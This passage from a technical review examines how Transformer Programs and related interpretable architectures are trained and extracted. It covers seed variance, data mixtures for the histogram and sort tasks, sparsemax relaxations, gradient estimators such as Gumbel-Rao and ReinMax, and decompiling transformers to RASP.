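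Picking the best seed makes sense for someone who needs one working program and can test it, but the best result reveals little about how often training works. If a method succeeds in one run out of five, at least one of five runs will succeed 67% of the time. If it succeeds in one run out of a hundred, a search over 240 models still has a 91% chance of finding a success. A table of best results can therefore make a reliable method and an unreliable one look the same. On double histogram, enriched training data raised the best seed from 97.5% to 100%, but the worst stayed at 32.0%.

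Selecting the best seed can also make replications hard to interpret. Friedman and colleagues reported a token accuracy of 98.40% on double histogram, and Oosterlaar and colleagues got 99.67% with the same model size. Both results came from the best of five seeds. Sochirca and colleagues got 64.11% and suspected that the original paper had left out a change to the settings, but Oosterlaar and colleagues' result makes that less likely.

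Bad luck with seeds doesn't explain the results well either. When Sochirca and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, they got five more scores for this model, all between 63% and 68%. Scores from independent seeds should differ more on such an unstable task. A shared seed or some unnoticed difference in the set-up would explain the results better.

### Repairing the histogram program with data

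The histogram program that had no label for 7 is the clearest case in which the training data determined the program's behaviour. If inputs are random, only one in 46,656 seven-token strings over six symbols repeats a single token throughout, so a training set of 16,000 examples will usually contain none.

Lee and colleagues ran another baseline model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 failures. The missing label accounts for only six of these, the strings with seven equal tokens. The other 36 contained a token that occurred six times, although 6 was an available answer. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole set would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

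To repair the model, Lee and colleagues replaced 45% of the random training inputs with inputs that have high counts. Of these, 60% consisted of one repeated token, and in the rest, one token filled at least half of the positions. They then retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five models were right on all 335,922 inputs. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only one baseline model had gone through the full check, but the five perfect results show that the new training mix is reliable for this task.

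### The same repair fails for sorting

Sorting had a similar weakness. One program turned 333333 into 133333. The hints above could lead to this kind of error. Among six random digits from 0 to 4, the smallest is 3 or more in only 0.4% of strings, so training would almost never penalize a rule that favours small digits at the first position. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has traced the error.

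Lee and colleagues tried six new mixtures of training data, with five seeds each, and tested every model on all 19,530 strings of one to six digits from 0 to 4:

| Training data | Failures for each of the five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs only | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% with high counts | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% with high counts | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% with high counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
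| 30% resembling the remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Distinct random inputs plus 30% difficult ones | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Distinct random inputs plus 50% difficult ones | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

With the 45% mixture, all five seeds correctly sorted every string of six equal digits, the inputs the mixture was meant to fix. But it caused more errors on other inputs. Lee and colleagues concluded that repeated difficult examples had replaced distinct ordinary ones, so they kept a base of random inputs without duplicates in the last two mixtures.

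One of these models made no errors, the only one in about 30 runs to do so. The model trained from the same seed with the 50% mixture made 14 errors. The mean for the 30% mixture is higher than the baseline's only because of one seed with 68 failures. The 30% mixture's median is 2, against 9 for random inputs. This might be a real improvement, but five seeds are too few to tell.

The new examples probably affected the two tasks so differently because the histogram program already counted correctly, so the examples mainly had to correct the step from count to answer. A sorting program built from hints has no comparable correct part, and giving more weight to the evidence for one rare case also changes its scores for ordinary strings.

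Adding more random data can also hurt accuracy. When Lee and colleagues increased the most-frequent dataset from 20,000 to 50,000 examples, mean token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%. All five seeds with more data scored below all five with less, which would happen by chance in only 1 of 252 such comparisons. Yet Sochirca and colleagues, using a different model size, found almost no effect from a similar increase. Neither group explains the difference, and in both studies more data again meant longer training.

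### Comparisons that changed several things

The largest reported gains from new training data come from comparisons that also changed other things:

| Task | Sequence accuracy | Changed along with the mix of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent | 16.45% → 57.60% | five times as many examples requested, k raised from 8 to 9, shortest inputs dropped, more ties in the test set |
| Addition | 2.73% → 58.48% | 2.5 times as many examples requested, k raised from 13 to 16, repeated examples allowed |
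| Addition with hints | 39.66% → 65.20% | 2.5 times as many examples requested, repeated examples allowed |

Of the two scores on the most-frequent task, the first comes from a hard model and the second from a soft one, so some of the gain might disappear when the soft model is converted to a program.

The addition scores also don't show that the model learned a general method, because many of the test sums probably occurred in training. There are at most 12,100 ways to write a sum of two numbers with one or two digits each, so a dataset of 50,000 must contain many repeats, and the new recipe doesn't keep training and test examples apart. The score of 58.48% does show that the model learned far more of the sums than before.

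The later runs, which reached 76.30% on addition and 84.22% on addition with hints, changed even more settings, including the number of heads and the length of training. The histogram and sorting repairs are better evidence about the effect of data because Lee and colleagues kept the model size fixed and tested on every possible input.

### Choosing a program through the architecture

Instead of changing the data, Zhang and colleagues steered their Discrete Transformer by removing options from the model. One task is to return the larger of the last two numbers, x and the previous number p. The usual model computes the answer in a sub-MLP. Its extracted formula simplifies to

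max(x, p) = p + ReLU(x − p)

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For x = 3 and p = 5, this gives 5 + 0 = 5.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model without sub-MLPs, so it could not compute the ReLU. Its attention heads learned to attend to the larger of the two numbers and copy it. Removing the sub-MLPs also worked for the minimum.

In the second experiment, they left the components alone and hid some information. In the spring task, the output y at step t follows from earlier outputs and the inputs x:

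yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When they masked the last two outputs, the model found another formula:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The two formulas are equivalent. The first formula, applied one step earlier, gives yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting this for yₜ₋₁ in the first formula cancels yₜ₋₂ and leaves the second formula.

Both experiments show that the program training finds by default is one of several that fit the data, and that a designer can rule out an unwanted one in advance. To do this, the designer has to know the alternative. For example, someone who removes the sub-MLPs has to expect that attention can perform the task without them.

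### Spare parts leave redundant code

On three simple tasks, the Discrete Transformer succeeded with all three seeds whenever it had the necessary parts, even with four layers of eight heads and eight sub-MLPs. But larger models produced longer programs. The program for adding the last two numbers has 22 lines in a model with one head and no sub-MLPs, and 123 lines in the four-layer model, where several heads may all copy the same number.

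To get shorter programs, Zhang and colleagues added an ℓ1 penalty, which charges the model for the absolute size of its weights. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the final sum, the training loss becomes

loss = squared error + 0.001 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

A variable that reduces the error by less than its weight costs is then pushed towards zero, and extraction can drop it. In models with four layers of four heads and four sub-MLPs, the effect was large:

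| Task | Lines without penalty | Lines with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 78 | 22 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 85 | 42 |
| Spring | 96 | 34 |

The programs stayed accurate, with errors below 0.01.

If two heads copy the same number, the penalty is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, so it doesn't directly favour one copy over two. It does discourage copies that partly cancel. In the attention-only program for the maximum, for example, two heads copy the same value with weights of 1.07 and −0.07. Their penalty is 1.14, while a single copy with a weight of 1 would have a penalty of 1.00.

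A Transformer Program could use the same penalty on its classifier. The penalty would not shorten the predicate rows or tables of the remaining components. A program that relies on many weak hints might also lose accuracy if the penalty removes the weakest ones. Friedman and colleagues list biasing training towards more interpretable programs as future work.

### Which cause is responsible

These experiments isolate some possible causes of a bad program better than others. Data is the best isolated, because of the histogram repair. Capacity comes next, because Zhang and colleagues varied model size while holding the task fixed, though only on tasks that nearly every model could learn. Oosterlaar and colleagues found that adding heads and MLPs usually helped, while adding layers rarely did, except on the most-frequent task. But they compared the best of five seeds for each size, so luck may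 explain part of the differences.

A seed fixes both the initialization and the gradient noise, so the spread between seeds measures only their combined effect. In the reversal experiment, some correct parts were put in by hand before training. This shows that a good enough start can rescue training, but not how much the choice of random start matters.

A researcher could separate the effects of initialization and Gumbel noise by training all 25 combinations of five sets of starting scores and five noise streams, with the data and batch order fixed. If runs with the same starting scores ended with similar accuracy whatever the noise, initialization would be the main cause. If their accuracy varied as much as that of runs with different starting scores, the noise would be the main cause. At 5 to 15 minutes per run, the experiment would take between two and about six hours on one graphics card.

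## Changes to the relaxation and whether they help

The experiments on data and model size kept the same training procedure, with Gumbel noise, a softmax and a falling temperature. Other experiments change it. *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, by Lai-Dang and colleagues, makes the most extensive changes to Transformer Programs. It replaces the relaxation and redesigns both kinds of attention head.

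### Sparsemax

Their relaxation mixes the usual softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax also turns scores into weights that sum to one, but it can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For a list of scores z, it returns the closest valid list of weights p:

sparsemax(z) = argmin_p ‖p − z‖²

This means subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero. The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to one. For the scores (1, 0.5, 0), the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0). A softmax of the same scores gives (0.51, 0.31, 0.19).

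During training, sparsemax receives noisy scores divided by the temperature, just as the softmax does. For the noisy scores (1.2, 1.6, −0.3) from the earlier gate example, the samples are:

| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.55, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | 0, 1, 0 |

A sparsemax sample is exactly one-hot when the highest noisy score exceeds the second highest by at least τ. Later layers then receive a single value instead of a blend. But the gradient through such a sample is zero, so the sample gives no information about how to change the scores.

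The earlier example with two tied options shows the cost. The loss is 0 for one option and 1 for the other, and the true rate is 0.25. These figures follow from the two formulas:

| Temperature | Softmax: average estimate (standard deviation) | Sparsemax: average estimate (standard deviation) | Sparsemax draws with zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.077 (0.009) | 0.151 (0.049) | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.167 (0.075) | 0.231 (0.25) | 54% |
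| 0.1 | 0.248 (0.60) | 0.250 (1.1) | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.250 (2.0) | 0.250 (3.5) | 99.5% |

Sparsemax has less bias than softmax at high temperatures and more variance at every temperature. At low temperatures, its variance is about the same as that of a softmax at a third of the temperature. Switching to sparsemax late in training therefore affects the gradient much as cooling the softmax further would.

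### The blend and its contradictory definition

Lai-Dang and colleagues combine the two samples as

y = (1 − α)·y_soft + α·y_sparse, with α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

τ₁ is the higher of two fixed temperatures. As the temperature falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1 and the blend moves from softmax to sparsemax. The aim is to explore many programs before committing to one.

The paper's appendix contradicts this outside the transition. It sets α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂. Under this rule, training would start with pure sparsemax, jump to softmax at τ₁, move gradually back to sparsemax, and jump to softmax again at τ₂. This is probably a mistake in the text, but anyone reimplementing the method has to decide which version to follow.

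The paper's hyperparameter table also omits τ₁ and τ₂. If the transition covers the whole standard range, from 3.0 to 0.01, the geometric schedule raises α to 0.5 by epoch 30 of 250 and to 0.94 by the middle of training, so most of the run would use sparsemax.

### Attention that mixes two rules

The new categorical head, called uncertainty-aware attention, computes two attention patterns. One comes from the usual predicate matrix. The other is score-based, with a real-valued score for each query-key pair. A small network chooses the balance g between them:

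A = g·A_cat + (1 − g)·A_score

The network's only input is a measure of uncertainty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the categorical pattern and a reference pattern. This divergence ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to log 2, or about 0.69. Lai-Dang and colleagues intend high divergence to favour score-based attention. But g is the output of a learned network, and the formula doesn't guarantee this effect.

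The reference pattern starts as an even spread over all positions and moves during training towards a one-hot copy of the categorical pattern. The even spread's share is τ/3, which falls to 0.3% at the final temperature of 0.01. If the categorical pattern is itself one-hot by then, the divergence for eight positions is about 0.001 whatever the sequence contains. The gate then receives nearly the same input for every query, so it can no longer respond to uncertainty.

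Such a head's exact conversion to code depends on the final value of g. If g is 1, the score-based part disappears and the usual conversion works. Suppose instead that g is 0.8, the categorical pattern points to an a, and the score-based pattern points to a b. The head then writes (0.8, 0.2, 0), which is not a category.

An exact conversion would still be possible if the hard model attended only to the position with the largest combined weight and the code included g and a k-by-k table of scores for each head. The paper's code excerpts include neither g nor the tables. They show ordinary predicate functions and calls to `select_closest`. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe extraction as largely unchanged and say the blending acts by influencing what the predicates learn. If a trained head still relies on its scores, such code computes something different from the model. The paper doesn't report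 how often the code and model agree, so it is uncertain whether this module keeps the guarantee that defines a Transformer Program.

### Counts that depend on position

The new numerical head adds position information to the values it sums. In the first layer, each match now contributes a value that depends on its position, instead of 1. This value uses both learned encodings and fixed sine waves.

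This could help with ordering, which equality matching handles badly. Suppose a match at position j contributes 1 + 2⁻ʲ. For the string abbc, with positions counted from 1, the sums are:

- a: 1 + 1/2 = 1.5
- b: 2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 2.375
- c: 1 + 1/16 = 1.0625

Sorting the tokens by these sums gives bac, the right answer to the most-frequent task. The whole-number part of each sum is the token's count, and the fraction breaks ties in favour of the token that appears first. This works for every string, because 2⁻ʲ is larger than the sum of the terms for all later positions. However, training may not find such values.

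Summing distinct position values makes the lookup tables larger. With eight positions, an ordinary first-layer count has nine possible values, while such a sum can have 256. A table with two such inputs grows from 81 entries to 65,536. With 16 positions, it would need over four billion entries. The paper's description of extraction covers the new relaxation and the blended attention, but not how to list the inputs these sums create.

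### The reported results

Lai-Dang and colleagues retrained the original method as a baseline and compared token accuracy and program length:

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Adaptive accuracy | Baseline lines | Adaptive lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.74% | 99.99% | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94% | 99.95% | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 66.78% | 91.81% | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98% | 99.86% | 945 | 895 |
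| Most-frequent | 76.44% | 80.80% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.69% | 99.93% | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck-2 | 97.98% | 98.14% | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The 25-point gain on double histogram is by far the largest, but it is measured against a weak baseline. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues reported 98.40% for the original method on this task, which is higher than the adaptive method's score. Results on double histogram depend heavily on the seed, and Lai-Dang and colleagues give only one score per task, with no spread between seeds. They describe a search over model sizes for their own programs and for standard transformers, but not for the baseline programs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the adaptive method beats the original when both are well tuned.

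The results on longer inputs are more encouraging for reversal. With a maximum length of 16, the adaptive method scored 83.11% on reversal with a vocabulary of 8, and 59.35% with a vocabulary of 16. Sochirca and colleagues retrained the original method separately and got 62.84% and 42.06%. On sorting in the hardest setting, the two methods scored about the same, at 87.6% and 88.09%. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different studies with different amounts of data.

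On ordinary text, the new method mostly shortened the programs. For classifying questions by answer type, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. For named entity recognition, the program shrank from 991 lines to 916, and the F1 score fell from 75.8 to 75.1.

### What a line means

Line counts are comparable only within the same study, because the studies count lines differently. Lai-Dang and colleagues define a line as an active component of the program: a branch or return statement in a predicate function, a call that selects or aggregates, or a step in computing the output scores. Their list doesn't mention the MLPs' lookup tables. Friedman and colleagues counted lines of formatted Python, and Lee and colleagues included blank lines and comments.

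A sparser relaxation also doesn't directly make the final code sparser. Every row of a hard predicate matrix has one target, whichever relaxation produced it, so a predicate function gets shorter only when more rows share a target. In one example, a double-histogram head has seven branches in the baseline program and four in the adaptive one. But eight rows with random targets would have 5.25 branches on average, so either number could easily arise by chance.

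### Separating the three changes

An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, is more informative than the headline results. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained all eight combinations of their three changes on the most-frequent task. Arranged by attention module, the accuracies show what the relaxation adds:

| New attention modules | Standard relaxation | New relaxation | Difference |
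|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.44% | 73.61% | −2.83 |
| Position-aware only | 76.26% | 75.01% | −1.25 |
| Uncertainty-aware only | 77.34% | 78.25% | +0.91 |
| Both | 78.62% | 80.80% | +2.18 |

On its own, the new relaxation lowered accuracy. Its average effect over the four rows is −0.25 points, compared with +3.4 for uncertainty-aware attention and +1.3 for position-aware attention. The gain from 76.44% to 80.80% thus seems to come mainly from the attention modules. Uncertainty-aware attention contributed most, but its conversion to code is in doubt.

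Based on the last two rows, the relaxation may still work well with uncertainty-aware attention. But each combination has only one score, so differences of one or two points could be luck. When Lee and colleagues trained a larger model on the same task with the standard recipe, the scores from five seeds spanned 1.5 points.

The ablation also weakens the claim about program length. The baseline program has 1,334 lines, and the other seven have between 850 and 1,028. Adding only position-aware attention shortened the program by 306 lines, though it is not obvious why this would simplify a program. The baseline program may have been unusually long.

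Lai-Dang and colleagues also state that their blend beats sparsemax used throughout training, but the ablation table they cite contains no such run. In a separate comparison of attention types, purely score-based attention reached 79.68% on double histogram, between the baseline and the adaptive method. But the figures for uncertainty-aware attention are identical to those for the full method, so they don't isolate that module's effect.

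### A second group's tests

Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of the adaptive method and tried it on the most-frequent task. They also tried a cyclic temperature, which falls, jumps back up and falls again. Reheating lets training revise choices that became fixed too early, but it leaves less time to cool in each cycle. For example, three equal cycles in 250 epochs would last about 83 epochs each.

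| Recipe | Mean token accuracy | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.78% | 80.90–82.40% |
| Adaptive method, reimplemented | 64.98% | 60.13–68.91% |
| Cyclic temperature | 55.38% | 47.63–59.33% |

With either change, the best seed scores more than 10 points below the standard recipe's worst seed, so bad luck with seeds can't explain the gap.

Other differences between the studies might explain their different results. Lee and colleagues did not run the original code, and the published description doesn't specify the transition temperatures or the direction of the clamp. They also changed how the model encodes categorical and numerical inputs. Their models had four layers of 16 heads and 2 MLPs, while Lai-Dang and colleagues searched only models with two or three layers and four or eight heads. The adaptive method has more components than the standard recipe, so it may need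 retuning for larger models. The results show that it is not an easy replacement for the standard recipe, but they don't refute the original scores.

The cyclic recipe started at a temperature of 2 instead of 3, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data. Its poor result is still consistent with evidence from another architecture that learns programs by gradient descent. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that annealing too quickly severely reduced performance, while training was reliable with a gradual schedule. Removing Gumbel-softmax sampling from the model's interpreter cut accuracy on new combinations of familiar operations to 5%.

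### Entropy regularization

Another option is to reward confident choices directly. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the options:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 1.10 for three equally likely options, 1.02 for the probabilities (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), and 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Adding a multiple of the entropy to the loss pushes the scores apart, so noisy samples match the most likely program more often. However, the penalty strengthens whichever option is most likely, even if it is wrong.

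Lee and colleagues tested this on addition, using three-layer models and examples balanced by how many carries they need. They compared it with position coupling, which leaves the relaxation alone and changes how the model numbers the positions of digits:

| Seed | Comparison recipe | Entropy penalty and longer training | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13877 | 90.23% | 91.79% | 89.46% |
| 27983 | 92.76% | 96.98% | 91.66% |
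| 47389 | 89.48% | 93.32% | 91.75% |
| 51229 | 94.22% | 92.71% | 91.57% |
| 56543 | 91.36% | 90.34% | 89.91% |
| Mean | 91.61% | 93.03% | 90.87% |

With the entropy penalty, three seeds improved and two got worse. The mean gain of 1.4 points is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The recipe also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and requested more data, and either change could account for a real improvement. The scores are token accuracies rather than sequence accuracies.

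### Averaging out part of the noise

The changes so far alter what the model samples or how confidently it samples. Other work keeps the sampled choice and improves the estimate of its gradient, using estimators from the straight-through family.

Paulus and colleagues start from the fact that many different noise values lead to the same choice. In ordinary straight-through training, the gradient depends on which of those values happened to occur, although the network's output does not. Their estimator, called Gumbel-Rao, averages over them:

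1. Draw a discrete choice, run the network with it once, and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each option.
2. Redraw the Gumbel noise K times, each time from the noise values that would have led to the same choice.
3. Compute the Jacobian of the softmax for each redraw and average the K results.
4. Multiply the average by the slopes from the first step.

The redraws are easy because the Gumbel-max trick can be described with random waiting times. Option i has the rate exp(φᵢ), and the option with the shortest wait wins. The winner's wait is a random draw from the exponential distribution divided by the sum of all rates. Each loser's wait is the winner's wait plus a fresh exponential draw divided by that loser's own rate. The negative logarithms of the waits are the new noisy scores.

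Take the gate with scores (1, 0.5, 0), and suppose that the second variable was chosen. Here are two possible redraws, with the slope of the second weight at a temperature of 0.1:

| Noisy scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 2.37, −0.26 | 0.000006 |
| 1.15, 1.27, 0.55 | 1.7 |

Both produce the same forward pass, but one gives almost no gradient and the other gives a large one. Averaging many redraws removes this variation. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, the average has no more variance than the original estimate and the same expected value, so the bias is unchanged.

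The benefit is largest at low temperatures. Paulus and colleagues trained a model to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by choosing a parse tree. On expressions of up to ten symbols, ten redraws raised accuracy from 38.8% to 66.4% at a temperature of 0.01, but only from 65.8% to 66.7% at a temperature of 1. Redrawing therefore helps little when the best temperature can be chosen freely. It might help a Transformer Program more, at least under the usual temperature schedule, because training has to end near discrete choices.

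Another reason to expect Gumbel-Rao to help is that a Transformer Program draws its gates and predicate rows once for the whole batch. Large batches therefore don't average out the noise that Gumbel-Rao removes, as they would if each example had its own draw. In the example of two tied options at a temperature of 0.1, ten redraws would cut the standard deviation from 0.60 to 0.19. In a full program, the noise from sampling the other discrete choices would remain.

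### ReinMax and its successors

ReinMax reduces the bias instead. Comparing option i with the sampled option j exactly requires the difference in loss, f(i) − f(j), which takes a separate run for every option. A simple straight-through estimator approximates this difference from the slope at j. ReinMax averages the slopes at i and j, as in the trapezoidal rule, which is exact when the loss is quadratic.

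It still needs only one run of the network. As Wang and Bui explain, it combines two straight-through gradients. If π holds the probabilities of the options and D is the one-hot sample, then

ReinMax gradient = 2 × (gradient with probabilities (π + D)/2) − ½ × (gradient with probabilities π)

The loss (y₁ − ½)² shows the difference. Both discrete choices give the same loss, so the right gradient is zero. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimates for the first score are:

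| Estimator | First option drawn (70%) | Second option drawn (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.084 |
| ReinMax | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |

On average, the simple estimator pushes the two scores towards a tie. ReinMax doesn't, but its estimates vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.19.

Wang and Bui traced most of ReinMax's extra variance to the first of its two terms, which depends on the random sample twice. Their first remedy, ReinMax-Rao, replaces that term with a Gumbel-Rao average, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. Their second, ReinMax-CV, uses a control variate. It subtracts a noisy quantity that rises and falls with the estimate, then adds back an approximation of that quantity's average. In their measurements, ReinMax-CV's bias and variance both fall between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao.

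Wang and Bui tested these estimators on six sizes of autoencoder for images of handwritten digits. The better of the two new estimators beat ReinMax in five sizes, by 0.3 to 0.7 points on test losses between about 100 and 127. It beat straight-through Gumbel-softmax in all six, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. ReinMax-Rao did best when each variable had 16 or 64 possible values. Large Transformer Programs have gates with dozens of options, so low variance may matter for them too. The averaging makes training about three times slower.

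None of the published experiments on Transformer Programs described here uses any of these estimators. Switching to one would change the noise, but it would also make the forward pass discrete, so later layers could no longer learn to depend on blends. A fair test would therefore need to compare the same model trained with the plain estimator, with ordinary straight-through, and with Gumbel-Rao or ReinMax. Double histogram would be a suitable task, since its soft models reach nearly perfect accuracy and then mostly lose it when converted to discrete programs.

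### Training first and decompiling afterwards

A more radical change is to drop the relaxation from training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* trains small GPT-2-type transformers in the ordinary way and looks for a program afterwards. Training needs no gates, Gumbel noise or annealing, so they can't reduce the model's accuracy.

The method first rewrites the whole network in D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention and real-valued matrices. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream is a sum of contributions that took different paths through the network. The rewritten program has a separate variable for each path. For instance, a first-layer head becomes four comparisons: tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions.

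This translation is exact if the network's layer normalization, which rescales the stream, behaves like a fixed linear operation. But the number of paths grows rapidly with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model with four heads became a 56-line program, while a four-layer model with four heads became a 16,201,616-line program.

The second stage therefore simplifies the program. It trains a gate on each connection, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the original network and the number of connections kept. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations, such as "key equals query". For both models trained on the most-frequent-character task, a three-line program was enough.

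Discrete choices are thus now made after training, when the network is simplified. They are easier to make at that stage because the network already solves the task and each gate only keeps or drops part of the network. In a Transformer Program, the gates select inputs during training, while the meaning of those inputs is still changing.

Decompilation counts as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended strongly on whether the network also worked on longer inputs. The researchers trained on lengths of up to 50 and tested on lengths of 51 to 150:

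| Tasks | Network works on longer inputs | Decompiled | Network fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The failures can be hard to predict. For balanced brackets with a limited nesting depth, the method worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3 because the layer normalization could not be replaced by a linear operation.

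The main disadvantage is the loss of exactness. A program that agrees with its network on 90% of inputs can differ from it on the cases someone wants to check, a risk that exact extraction avoids. D-RASP programs can also be harder to read line by line. The sorting program contains a matrix of real numbers instead of a matching rule, and one of its operations matched nothing in the library, so the researchers had to infer what it does from its output on sample inputs.

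Ordinary training also does not guarantee that a network will convert into a program, and the networks that fail to decompile may be the ones that most need inspection. When the program had to match the network only on input lengths used in training, some of the failed networks could be decompiled, but others still yielded no short program, even on inputs they handled well.
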